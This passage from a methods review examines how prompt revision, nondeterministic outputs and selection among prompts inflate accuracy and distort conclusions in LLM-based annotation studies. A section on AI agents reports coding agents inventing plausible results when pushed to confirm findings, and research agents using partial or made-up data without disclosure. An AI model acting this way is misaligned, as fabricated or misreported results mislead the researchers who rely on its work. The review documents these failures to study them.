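However, the F1 score covers only whether a finding was present, not how severe it was, and all the reports came from one institution. The extracted data also agreed only moderately with an expert's reading of the scans, with a kappa of 0.424 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the reports, since radiologists write them to explain a patient's symptoms and often leave out minor findings. The F1 score supports the claim that GPT-4 can read these reports, but not that the reports are a good record of patients' spines.

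In the multiple sclerosis study, trained staff and several models first extracted the data separately. Neurology specialists then made their own version using the reports, the staff's answers and the models' answers. Two specialists and two assistant physicians reviewed this material and unanimously agreed on a reference, which the team used to improve the prompt. Showing the specialists the models' answers exposed some of the staff's mistakes, but it also let the models' answers influence the standard used to score them. A specialist may accept a plausible answer already on the page, and is unlikely to notice a mistake that the staff and the models share.

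In the published error counts, total errors for the five models tested with both the first and the last prompt fell from 373 to 301 out of 2,700 answers. All of this improvement came from two of the 18 variables, current and previous drug treatments, where errors fell from 153 to 58 after the team told the models to give only the names of active substances. Errors on the other 16 variables rose from 220 to 243. Errors on walking distance, one of those 16, rose from 22 to 33, although the team had added an instruction for that variable. Some of these increases may be due to chance, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.7.

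To reduce errors further, Poser and colleagues accepted an answer when at least two of three models gave it. This left 36 deviations from the reference in 540 values, or 6.7%. They excluded three other values on which no two models agreed, rather than counting them as errors. They then reread the 36 deviations and judged 28 to be defensible, for example because a date was only a few days off. The 1.48% error rate in the abstract counts only the remaining eight. The same review cut the specialists' errors from 22 to 11, so the models went from having more errors than the specialists to having fewer.

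The team reread only answers that deviated from the reference, so the recount could lower the error rate but not raise it, though many of the 28 decisions may be fair. Answers that wrongly matched the reference still counted as correct. The article also does not mention blinding the reviewers to which answers came from the models.

Poser and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted the prompt too closely to their data, and that its reliability applies only to the data set they developed it for. The 1.48% is therefore a poor guide to how the prompt would perform on reports outside the original 30. The study's evidence for combining several models is stronger, because with the same prompt the combined answers had fewer errors than any single model's.

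### The case against using language models for analysis

Kosch and Feger's advice on using language models for most data analysis is "just don't do it". They argue that even correct use cannot guarantee a valid result, because training data are biased and outputs are unstable. They contrast this with p-hacking, which misuses neutral statistical techniques and which others can uncover by repeating the analysis. Where a model is justified, they want researchers to record how they developed the prompt, run it repeatedly to check its stability, and preregister it.

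The comparison with statistical tests is the weak point in Kosch and Feger's objection. In an annotation study, the model usually replaces a human annotator, and human annotators are also biased and inconsistent. No method of labelling text guarantees validity, so researchers have to measure how often their method makes mistakes. Ziegeler and colleagues could measure this because they had human answers for 230 untouched reports. The objection is much stronger where no such answers exist, for instance when a model interprets interviews and the researcher judges the interpretation by how convincing it sounds.

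The suggestion to ask first whether a conventional method would be enough is also sensible, but the answer depends partly on how much time and money a model would save. In the multiple sclerosis study, the models reduced about five hours of staff time to a few minutes, for less than a dollar. A clinic loses much of that saving if it has to develop and check a new prompt for its own reports.

### Prompting as a scientific method

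In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Ari Holtzman and Chenhao Tan reply that it is a category error to treat the prompt as an obstacle to measuring the model. A language model is a probability distribution, and it needs a prompt and a decoding method to become a complete system that researchers can evaluate. They count better results from a better prompt as an ability of that system, much as programmers measure a program's speed on particular hardware. They think the real problem is that researchers optimize their prompts too little.

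This is convincing for claims about what a model can do. If a prompt gets a model to solve a type of problem, earlier failed prompts do not matter, as long as the prompt also works on new problems of that type. Holtzman and Tan's own example shows why this condition is needed. Bubeck and colleagues (2023) tried out an early version of GPT-4 and found a range of apparently new abilities. McCoy and colleagues (2024) then used careful prompting to show that some of these abilities were narrower than they looked. The model could decode messages written in a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding them.

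Holtzman and Tan's argument, like their defence of prompt sensitivity, does not apply to the newspaper study, which uses the model only as an instrument. They restrict their case to understanding, developing and controlling language models, so they and Kosch and Feger are mostly discussing different kinds of research.

### Shah's procedure for revising prompts

Chirag Shah agrees that ad hoc prompt revision is dangerous in research, but wants to make it systematic. The procedure in *From Prompt Engineering to Prompt Science with Humans in the Loop* borrows from qualitative research, where two people develop a shared codebook for labelling texts:

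1. The researchers start with any reasonable prompt.
2. Two assessors independently judge a batch of outputs, discuss their disagreements and revise the criteria until they agree well enough.
3. They use these criteria to judge further outputs and revise the prompt until enough outputs pass.
4. As an optional last step, ideally with different assessors, they check random samples from the whole process.

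In one demonstration, the model Mistral rephrased questions so that researchers could test whether other models answered them consistently. Two researchers needed three rounds to agree on what made the new questions relevant and diverse enough. They wanted 75% of the outputs to meet these criteria. About half did at first, and at least 80% did after two more rounds of revision.

Settling the criteria before revising the prompt makes it harder to lower the standard to what the model can do, and documenting the discussions lets others see why the wording changed. But the assessors still develop their criteria by reading model outputs, so the criteria can drift in step 2. Agreement shows only that two assessors apply a standard in the same way, and colleagues who share a hypothesis can agree on a biased standard. Using assessors who are unaware of the hypothesis would address this bias more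 directly, but Shah does not require it.

The optional last step is the most useful for catching a prompt that fits only the outputs its developers saw. In another demonstration, GPT-4 labelled what users of Bing Chat wanted, and two new researchers independently labelled fresh data. Their labels agreed well with each other and with the model's. In the rephrasing demonstration, a senior researcher checked random samples but also made small changes to the prompt, so the checks did not fully cover the final version. Shah estimates that the procedure costs at least three times as much as ordinary prompt revision, even without the last step.

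### When an AI agent does the iterating

A researcher can also hand the whole loop to an AI agent that runs code, reads the results and revises its own work, but the researcher's expectation can still influence the agent through the instructions. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) warns that stating a prior belief or asking for supporting evidence may shape an agent's work. The closest evidence comes from agents that analyse data or run experiments, not agents that rewrite annotation prompts.

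Asher and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents four published political science data sets with null or nearly null results. According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. But when the prompt presented the search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents searched systematically through alternative analyses. The estimates became more inflated where the research design left more choices open. A request to "improve the prompt" could have a similar effect, since it sounds like good practice and does not mention a desired result.

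Balani and Panda's experiment suggests that slanted instructions distort conclusions, though not always in the intended direction. They gave a model fixed summaries of study results and varied the request. The model wrongly dismissed a genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses when asked to be brutally critical, but in none of 30 after a neutral request. When asked to look for signs of significance in a study too small to settle the question, it misinterpreted the result all 30 times, mostly by declaring a credible null result. The experiment used only one summary for each type of result, and another language model graded the answers, so these rates may not apply more widely.

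*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested prompts that nudged agents to confirm published results. On tasks that were impossible to reproduce, accuracy fell to 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. The agents abandoned their correct verdict that the analysis could not be completed and invented plausible results, filling gaps with numbers from the published paper. As in the newspaper example, average accuracy rose despite this bias toward the expected answer, slightly for Claude Code (93.4% to 94.1%) and clearly for Codex (62.1% to 74.1%).

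The bias can also be part of the agent's design. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two systems that carry out machine learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both score their own experiments to decide which to develop or report, and the scoring step can see results on the test data. The researchers took sets of five experiments and reversed the order of their test results, leaving the training and validation results unchanged. The experiment with the best training and validation results now had the worst test result, and the one with the worst had the best. Agent Laboratory's rate of choosing the experiment with the best training and validation results fell from 78.5% to 43.5%, and The AI Scientist v2's fell from 82% to 31.5%. The AI Scientist v2's rate of choosing the experiment with the worst training and validation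 results rose from 0% to 49%.

Once a system has used test data to choose among experiments, those data no longer provide an independent check on the one it chose, even though a poor test result is a legitimate reason to doubt an experiment. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the two systems deliberately picked flattering metrics, but found that both sometimes used only part of the data they were given, or made up new data, without disclosing it in the paper.

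Such problems are hard to see in the finished paper. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for them, it classified 51% of cases correctly from the paper alone and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Agents whose work is logged automatically are therefore easier to check than people, who rarely write down every prompt they tried.

Agents also have the advantage that researchers can rerun them from the start, whereas a human researcher would remember the first attempt. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) warns against relying on agents to correct their own selective reporting, and proposes replaying the agent and its analysis on subsamples of the data. The replays show how much more likely the agent is to select an analysis when its result looks favourable, and the method uses this to correct the final statistics.

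## Why tuning against inconsistent outputs overstates performance

Suppose a language model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and a researcher sees it fail. The researcher edits the prompt and asks again. If the edit makes no difference, the model still has a 60% chance of answering correctly, just as it would with the old prompt. When it does answer correctly, the edit appears to have worked.

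If a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the old prompt gets about 60 right and 40 wrong. After a useless edit, about 24 of the 40 failures become successes and 24 of the 60 successes become failures, so the score stays at 60. A researcher who reruns only the failures sees the 24 new successes but not the 24 new failures. If the researcher instead accepts an edit only when the model then answers a question correctly five times in a row, a useless edit passes 8% of the time.

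Inconsistent answers are common on difficult tests. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each of 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times, with the temperature at zero. For about 18% of the questions, it answered correctly in most runs but not all when given the standard prompt. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would get more of these questions right every time. But researchers mostly work on prompts for tasks that their model does not yet do reliably.

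### Where the inconsistency comes from

The most familiar source of inconsistent outputs is sampling at temperatures above zero. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), almost every run at a temperature of 0.7 produced a new text. Different texts can still express the same answer, so this variation matters less for one-word labels than for essays.

Setting the temperature to zero, where a model still allows it, reduces the variation but does not remove it. When the same researchers repeated identical requests at temperature zero, 24% of GPT-4o-mini's outputs and 9% of Llama 3.1 8B's were distinct. This happens because computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks,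 and that may change everything it writes afterwards.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains why identical requests lead to different rounding. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The same request can therefore get a different answer when the server is busier. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so a researcher who scored only this fact would have seen no inconsistency.

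The lab then used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. A test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26 with the faster of two versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for running models. The method helps researchers who run open models themselves, but customers of a commercial API cannot install it.

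The size of the effect depends on the task. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero with 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Across these combinations, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, a 30-problem mathematics competition, and 1.04 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. For a small Qwen model that writes shorter answers, the standard deviations were 1.71 points on AIME'24 and 0.83 on MATH500. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed nearly all of this variation. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the timing of parallel computations. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation because the same calculation on the same batch gives exactly the same result every time.

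Short labels are fairly stable across repeated runs. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, scored the same instruction on the same 600 items in separate runs at temperature zero. Between any two runs, at most 1.5% of items changed from right to wrong or back on tasks that asked for a category label, compared with up to 9.8% on mathematics problems with longer answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that when the temperature is above zero, rounding matters mainly for words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. In the newspaper study, rounding would thus mainly affect borderline comments and hardly affect obvious insults. According to *PromptResponse* (2026), Atil and colleagues found larger effects, with accuracy fluctuating by up to 15% between supposedly deterministic runs of five models.

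A provider can also change the model between two runs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 API endpoints hourly for more than four months, comparing the probabilities each endpoint gave for a single token. The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints but could not confirm them. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose hosts may have changed how they ran the model rather than the model itself.

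Such changes can reverse a finding. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. A dated version name may not prevent this. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in which the average effect was 1.176 in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight repetitions in June. The researchers checked that the protocol and model name were the same, and concluded that OpenAI had changed the model without announcing it. This is a single case, and an undetected fault could also produce a result of exactly zero.

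A researcher who ran version three of a prompt in May and version seven in June cannot tell whether a difference in the results came from the prompt or from a change in the model. Rerunning both versions on the same day makes a model update a much less likely explanation.

A model's answers depend on how a prompt is worded, even when the meaning stays the same. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried three similar instructions with Google's PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8%, "Let's solve the problem together." 60.5%, and "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." 49.4%.

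Wording can also change single answers without changing the overall score. Meincke and colleagues compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". For GPT-4o, the polite version raised the success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another, but over all 198 questions the two versions did not differ significantly. This inconsistency is hard to notice because rerunning the improved question confirms the improvement, and the researcher is not looking at the questions the edit made worse.

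### The winner's curse

Researchers can avoid being misled by single questions if they compare prompts by their scores on a whole set of items. But the best of several scores is still likely to be too high, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

Suppose that *K* prompts all have the same true accuracy *p*, meaning their accuracy over an unlimited supply of similar items. On *n* independently chosen items, each prompt scores *p* plus an error, and the standard deviation of that error is

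σ = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The errors average zero, but the researcher keeps the prompt with the largest one. If the errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, the best score exceeds the true accuracy by κ_*K* · σ on average, where κ_*K* is the expected value of the largest of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two prompts, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100, so the first few extra prompts add the most to the overstatement.

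If ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 70% and are tested on 100 items, σ is 4.6 percentage points, and the highest-scoring prompt scores on average 1.54 × 4.6 ≈ 7 points too high. The researcher would report about 77% for a prompt that is no better than the other nine and would score about 70% on new items.

In practice, the errors are not independent, because all the prompts answer the same items. If the set happens to contain many easy ones, every score goes up. This shared error gives no prompt an advantage over another, so choosing the best prompt does not select for it. Only the remaining error counts. If half of the error variance is shared, the excess is 1.54 × 4.6 × √0.5, or 5 points. Quadrupling the number of items halves it:

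| Items | Average excess, independent errors | Average excess, half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 points | 5 points |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |

The shared error can still make the reported score too high or too low in any one study, but it does not bias the score in a particular direction.

The newspaper example had seven prompt versions and 200 comments. If all seven had a true accuracy of 85% and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 88%, which is what version seven scored. Version one's 79% would be unusually low for a prompt with a true accuracy of 85%, so some of the improvement is probably real, but the 88% alone cannot show how much.

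Running each prompt several times removes part of the problem. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of a score into prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently across runs, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a model always answers half the questions correctly and gets each of the others right 40% of the time. Its accuracy is 70%, and the total variance per question is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Prediction noise accounts for 0.12 of this and data noise for 0.09.

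If ten prompts all behave this way on the same 100 questions, they share the data noise, and the best score is about 5.3 points too high. Averaging five runs of each prompt reduces the excess to 2.4 points. But no number of runs removes the data noise, so a model that always gave the same answer could still score too high on a lucky set of questions. Averaging also helps less when prompts succeed on different questions, as Meincke and colleagues' polite and commanding versions did.

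Wang measured both kinds of noise in comparisons between pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by 11 points for an ordinary test to detect the difference. Comparing them question by question and averaging repeated runs reduces the required difference to 2 to 4 points. These methods could well help at least as much when comparing two prompts for the same model, since the prompts tend to succeed and fail on similar questions.

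Selecting among prompts also makes false positives more likely in significance tests. If a researcher runs ten independent tests at the .05 level and no real effect exists, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance is lower when the prompts produce similar labels, because their tests tend to produce false positives together. If all ten prompts gave identical labels, the tests would be identical too, and the chance would be 5%. For ten rewrites of one prompt, it will usually be between 5% and 40%.

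### Early signs in prompt research

Yang and colleagues' 2023 paper introduced OPRO, a method in which a language model writes new instructions after seeing earlier ones and their scores. By default, it writes 1,600 instructions, eight at each of 200 steps. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, the researchers scored the instructions on 20% of each task's examples, at most 50, and kept the rest for testing. Accuracy with the instructions OPRO found was often 5 to 20% higher on the scoring examples than on the test examples. Luck alone could explain much of this gap. By the formula above, if 1,600 prompts all had a true accuracy of 80%, the best score on 50 examples would be more than ten points too high, even if the prompts shared half their error variance.

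Yang and colleagues acknowledged this overfitting but did not set aside a validation set. They argued that overfitting does less harm when it affects all instructions about equally, because the instruction with the best training score is then still a good choice. That justifies using the training score to choose a prompt, but not reporting it as the prompt's accuracy. They did report test accuracy separately. However, their main GSM8K table shows the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models, so the test data also influenced the selection. The resulting bias is probably small, since accuracy on the 1,319 test problems had a standard error of about one percentage point.

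Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tried to reproduce five published effects of prompting on reasoning. They tested six models on 750 questions they had checked by hand and found almost no significant differences. Adding "Let's think step by step" had improved accuracy by an average of about 36% in the original study, but made no difference on average in theirs. Repeating the question improved results only for the two Llama 3 models.

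The clearest example of selection in their paper is EmotionPrompt, which adds sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to prompts. The original paper tested 11 of these sentences and advertised a relative improvement of 115%. Vaugrante and colleagues found that it emphasized the results of the best-performing sentence. From the same published results, they calculated an average improvement over all 11 sentences of 4.42% on the tasks behind the 115% figure, and 2.58% across all benchmarks. Some sentences may really work better than others, but finding out would require testing the winning sentence on new tasks.

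The failed replications are weaker evidence that the original gains were luck, because Vaugrante and colleagues used different questions and mostly newer models, some of which reason step by step without being told to. A test with 150 questions per benchmark can also miss an improvement of two or three points, about what the original study of repeated questions reported.

### Hu and Tang's experiments

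Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse directly by letting language models rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, the model gets its current instruction, a description of the task and four examples it got wrong, and writes four new versions of the instruction. A program scores each version on a small selection set, and the best one replaces the current instruction only if it scores higher. The loop runs for 20 generations and normally reuses the same selection set throughout. They also held out 600 items that played no part in writing or choosing the instructions.

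They write the measured gain of version *k* over the current instruction as

measured gain = Δ_*k* + *c* + η_*k*,

where Δ_*k* is the true gain, *c* is an error shared by all the new versions, and η_*k* is an error specific to version *k*. The new versions share an error because the loop compares them with the same instruction on the same items. Let *s*² be the variance of the true gains and *e*² the variance of the specific errors. With *K* versions and fresh items, the best version's gain is overstated on average by

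(1 − *h*²) · √(*s*² + *e*²) · κ_*K*, with *h*² = *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²).

The quantity *h*² is the proportion of the measured differences between versions that is real. If all versions are equally good, *s* and *h* are zero and the formula reduces to *e* · κ_*K*, the result from the worked example. If the versions differ greatly in quality, *h*² is close to one and the overstatement is small. In Hu and Tang's runs, the specific errors made up 44 to 60% of the error variance, so it is realistic to assume that about half is shared.

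Accepting only rewrites that appear to improve the instruction adds to the bias. Suppose a rewrite makes the instruction worse by one standard error. Its measured gain is correct on average, but the loop accepts it only when luck makes it look better than the current instruction. For accepted rewrites like this, the measured gain overstates the true gain by about 1.5 standard errors on average.

Harmful rewrites were common. The starting instructions were single sentences such as "Classify the question.", and the first rewrite often improved on them. Only 4 to 39% of later rewrites, depending on the model and task, were better than the instruction they were meant to replace. With 16 selection items, the top-scoring version's real advantage over its generation's average was 1 to 51% of its measured advantage.

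Hu and Tang then ran a preregistered study, fixing the design and five hypotheses in a dated plan before the first run. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). They did eight runs for each combination of model, task and selection-set size. In the table, "inflation" is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its accuracy on the held-out items. "Real gain" is its improvement over the starting instruction on the held-out items. Both are in percentage points.

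| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Inflation fell from 13–20 points with 16 items to 1–5 points with 256. The drop was statistically significant in every row except Banking77 (*p* = .058). On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection-set score rose by 12.5 points even though the instruction had not improved.

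The other hypotheses had less support. Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to produce better instructions, which was true on TREC but not on GSM8K. In earlier runs, loops with 16 items had made the Banking77 instruction about five points worse, but this loss did not reappear. Hu and Tang also expected two stricter rules for accepting rewrites to beat the simple one. The first used pilot results to set a larger required gain, and its instructions averaged 2.1 points worse than the simple rule's. The second chose a version on half of the selection set and confirmed it on the other half, and its instructions averaged 1.6 points worse. Neither difference was significant. With 16 items, the second rule had only eight for choosing and eight for confirming, so the result is weak evidence about splitting a larger data set.

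The formula predicted the average overstatement well for changes accepted in the first generation (9.0 points predicted and 9.1 observed with 16 items), although it was off by several points for individual tasks. It does not cover later generations, which reuse the same items. Inflation grew from 7.6 points in the first three generations to 13.6 in the last ten. Reuse may also cause what Hu and Tang call lock-in, where a better instruction fails to beat one that scored high by luck. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not isolate the cause.

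They also tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a good instruction instead of a single sentence. This is closer to the late stages of prompt development, when few real improvements remain. In the four planned runs per task with 16 items, the loop's apparent gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. With 256 items, the apparent gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, of which 4.3 and 1.8 were real.

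The validation scores of two widely used prompt optimizers had the same problem. GEPA has a model reflect on failures and rewrite the instruction, then returns the candidate with the best validation score. With 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 scored answers, this score implied a gain of 38.8 points on TREC when the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, it implied 18.8 points when the real gain was 1.2, and on GSM8K it implied 6.2 points for an instruction that was 0.9 points worse. With 256 items, the implied and real gains differed by at most 3 points. But the real gains were no larger than with 16 items, perhaps because the smaller set required fewer scored answers per rewrite, which let GEPA try about ten times as many rewrites.

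MIPROv2 instead searches a fixed set of proposed instructions. On TREC, its real gain was 11.4 points with 256 validation items and 5.8 with 16. On Banking77 with 16 validation items, it returned instructions that were 1.6 points worse than the starting instruction, although their validation scores implied a gain of 5 points. These results don't contradict the gains in the original GEPA paper, which come from separate test sets.

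Checking a loop's progress takes few new items. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. For loops with 16 selection items, this removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still too large to confirm an improvement of a few points, which they estimate would take a few hundred items. Fang and colleagues likewise advise annotators to keep human-labelled texts strictly separate from prompt development.

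### From automated loops to human researchers

A person revising prompts by hand does something similar to Hu and Tang's loops. *Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?* (2025) gives an unusually open account of the process. The first author ran a prompt over the data set, judged the outputs partly by numbers and partly by reading them, rewrote the prompt in response to failures, and judged the new version on the same data. The author repeated this until content with the result, which took five prompts.

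Tuning by hand differs from an automated loop mainly in the number of attempts. Hu and Tang's loops could score 80 rewrites in 20 generations. For equally good prompts, κ is 1.16 with five attempts and about 2.4 with 80, so a person who tries five should benefit less from luck on the same number of items. People can also reject a rewrite that scores well for a silly reason, and may write better ones than a small Qwen model does. But better rewrites do not remove the inflation. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions for the 1.5-billion-parameter one, the real gains on TREC rose to between 26 and 33 points, but inflation with 16 items was still 14 to 22 points across the three tasks.

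Other differences could make a person's results more biased. Someone who reads a dozen outputs and decides that the new prompt "looks better" uses an even smaller selection set than the loops did and scores it less consistently. The loops also had correct answers for every item and no hypothesis that could influence when they stopped.

The same mechanism applies to a person who rewrites a prompt six times, since it only requires comparing several prompts on a limited set of items and keeping the one that seems best. Hu and Tang's figure of 13 to 20 points does not carry over, because they did not test human prompt writers. Researchers can estimate the size of the effect in their own study by scoring the first and final prompts on new items.

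## How much prompt choice changes the conclusions of a study

An inflated accuracy score does not always lead to a wrong finding, and a study can reach a wrong finding even when accuracy is high. In the earlier example, selective corrections raised accuracy but created a false difference between two newspapers. In one task on children's essays, Baumann and colleagues found cases where a model with an F1 score of 0.93 still produced wrong statistical conclusions about half the time.

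They define LLM hacking in terms of such conclusions. Let θ* be the correct conclusion, Φ the set of all reasonable configurations, and θ̂(φ) the conclusion a researcher reaches with configuration φ. LLM hacking occurs whenever θ̂(φ) ≠ θ*. Two quantities follow from this:

- **Risk** is the probability of a wrong conclusion when a researcher picks a configuration at random from Φ. It is an average over all reasonable configurations.
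- **Feasibility** is 1 if at least one configuration in Φ leads to a particular wrong conclusion, and 0 if none does. It makes no difference how many other configurations give the right answer.

Risk applies to a researcher who chooses one configuration without looking at the results, and feasibility to one who can try every configuration and keep a favourite. A researcher who rewrites a prompt six times after reading the outputs falls somewhere between the two.

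### Four kinds of wrong conclusion

Suppose a researcher tests at *p* < .05 whether the share of hostile comments differs between the Courier and the Herald, with 100 comments from each. If the human labels are correct, the model's labels can mislead the researcher in four ways:

| Error | Hostile by human labels (Courier, Herald) | Hostile by model labels (Courier, Herald) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
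| Type I | 40, 40 | 50, 30 | Finds a difference that does not exist |
| Type II | 50, 30 | 45, 38 | Misses a real difference |
| Type S | 50, 30 | 30, 50 | Finds a difference in the wrong direction |
| Type M | 50, 30 | 60, 25 | Finds the right direction but the wrong size |

The S stands for sign and the M for magnitude. Type M errors vary in size. In the last row, the model's difference of 35 percentage points is 75% larger than the true difference of 20. Baumann and colleagues average these relative deviations over all effects where the model's labels give a significant result in the right direction.

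### Error rates in 37 annotation tasks

To measure how often such errors occur, Baumann and colleagues collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets. The tasks included judging the politeness of requests on Wikipedia, the stance of tweets and the economic ideology of party manifestos. Eighteen models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families produced 13 million labels at temperature zero, with five to seven prompts per task. Of the 199 prompts, 72 were paraphrases made for the study, and the others came from earlier work or followed the original annotation guidelines.

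The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses. For each one, they split a dataset into two groups, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, or tweets with and without the word "Trump", and checked whether a label was more common in one group. They ran a logistic regression with the human labels and another with the labels from each configuration. They counted an error if the two regressions differed in the direction of the effect or in whether it was significant.

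The table shows some of the results, in percent. "Random labels" is a baseline that assigns every label by chance.

| Model | Type I | Type II | Type S | Type M | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 40.5 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 41.5 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 48.2 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 77.1 | 50.3 |
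| Random labels | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | – | 52.6 |

The strongest models' overall risk of a wrong conclusion, about 31%, gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o's labels led to a wrong conclusion for 26% of the hypotheses without a difference and 36% of those with one. The smallest models had almost the same overall risk as random labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant result in the right direction, the estimated size of the difference was within 10% of the true size in only 2.7% of cases.

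The risk also depended heavily on the task. For GPT-4o, it ranged from 2% for detecting humour to 52% for one of the essay tasks. Agreement among trained annotators did not predict the risk, so a task on which they almost always agree can still produce unreliable findings when a model labels the data.

These rates depend on treating the regression with human labels as the truth. If that regression gives *p* = .06, the hypothesis counts as having no effect, and a few changed labels are enough to produce a "false positive" at *p* = .04. Type I errors were most common just above the threshold, at close to 70%, but errors remained common for hypotheses far from it. Baumann and colleagues also tested whether the estimates from the regressions with human and LLM labels differed significantly. For GPT-4o, they did in only 45% of the Type I errors and 61% of the Type II errors. Many of the errors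 may therefore be small shifts across the .05 line, though this matters little to a reader who sees only "significant" or "not significant".

### What a search across models and prompts can find

The feasibility rates are much higher than the average risk. At least one configuration produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one configuration missed it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. At least one configuration also gave the right conclusion for at least 96% of the hypotheses of either kind, so a researcher could have defended almost any result by choosing the configuration that produced it.

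The abstract of the paper attributes this to "just a handful of prompt paraphrases", but the search also included 18 models. With up to seven prompts each, that makes as many as 126 configurations per task, some of them with one-billion-parameter models that few researchers would choose today. An appendix gives the rates for narrower searches:

| Wrong conclusion | All 18 models | Seven best models | Seven best models, two or more prompts on the same model |
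|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | 94.4% | 69.7% | 59.0% |
| Real difference hidden | 98.1% | 68.1% | 61.4% |
| Direction reversed | 68.3% | 19.9% | 13.3% |

Restricting the search to good models makes it much harder to reverse a finding, but hiding or inventing one remains possible in about two thirds of cases. The last column counts a wrong conclusion only if at least two prompts for the same model produced it. This requirement lowers the rates by only 7 to 11 percentage points, so confirming a result with a second wording on the same model is a weak check.

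Baumann and colleagues do not report how often a researcher could get a false positive by varying only the prompt with one fixed model, which is the case closest to ordinary prompt iteration. For GPT-4o, their other figures put this rate between 26 and 70%. The lower limit is the average prompt's false positive rate, which at least one prompt must match or exceed. The upper limit is the success rate of a search that also includes the six other top models. By the same reasoning, choosing among the tested prompts for GPT-4o could hide a real difference in 32 to 68% of cases and reverse it in 4 to 20%. A researcher who writes more than seven prompts could exceed the upper limits.

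### Why prompts explain so little of the risk

In the same study, prompt choices account for less than 1% of the explained variance in risk. This is consistent with the feasibility rates, because a search can almost always succeed even when the average effect is tiny.

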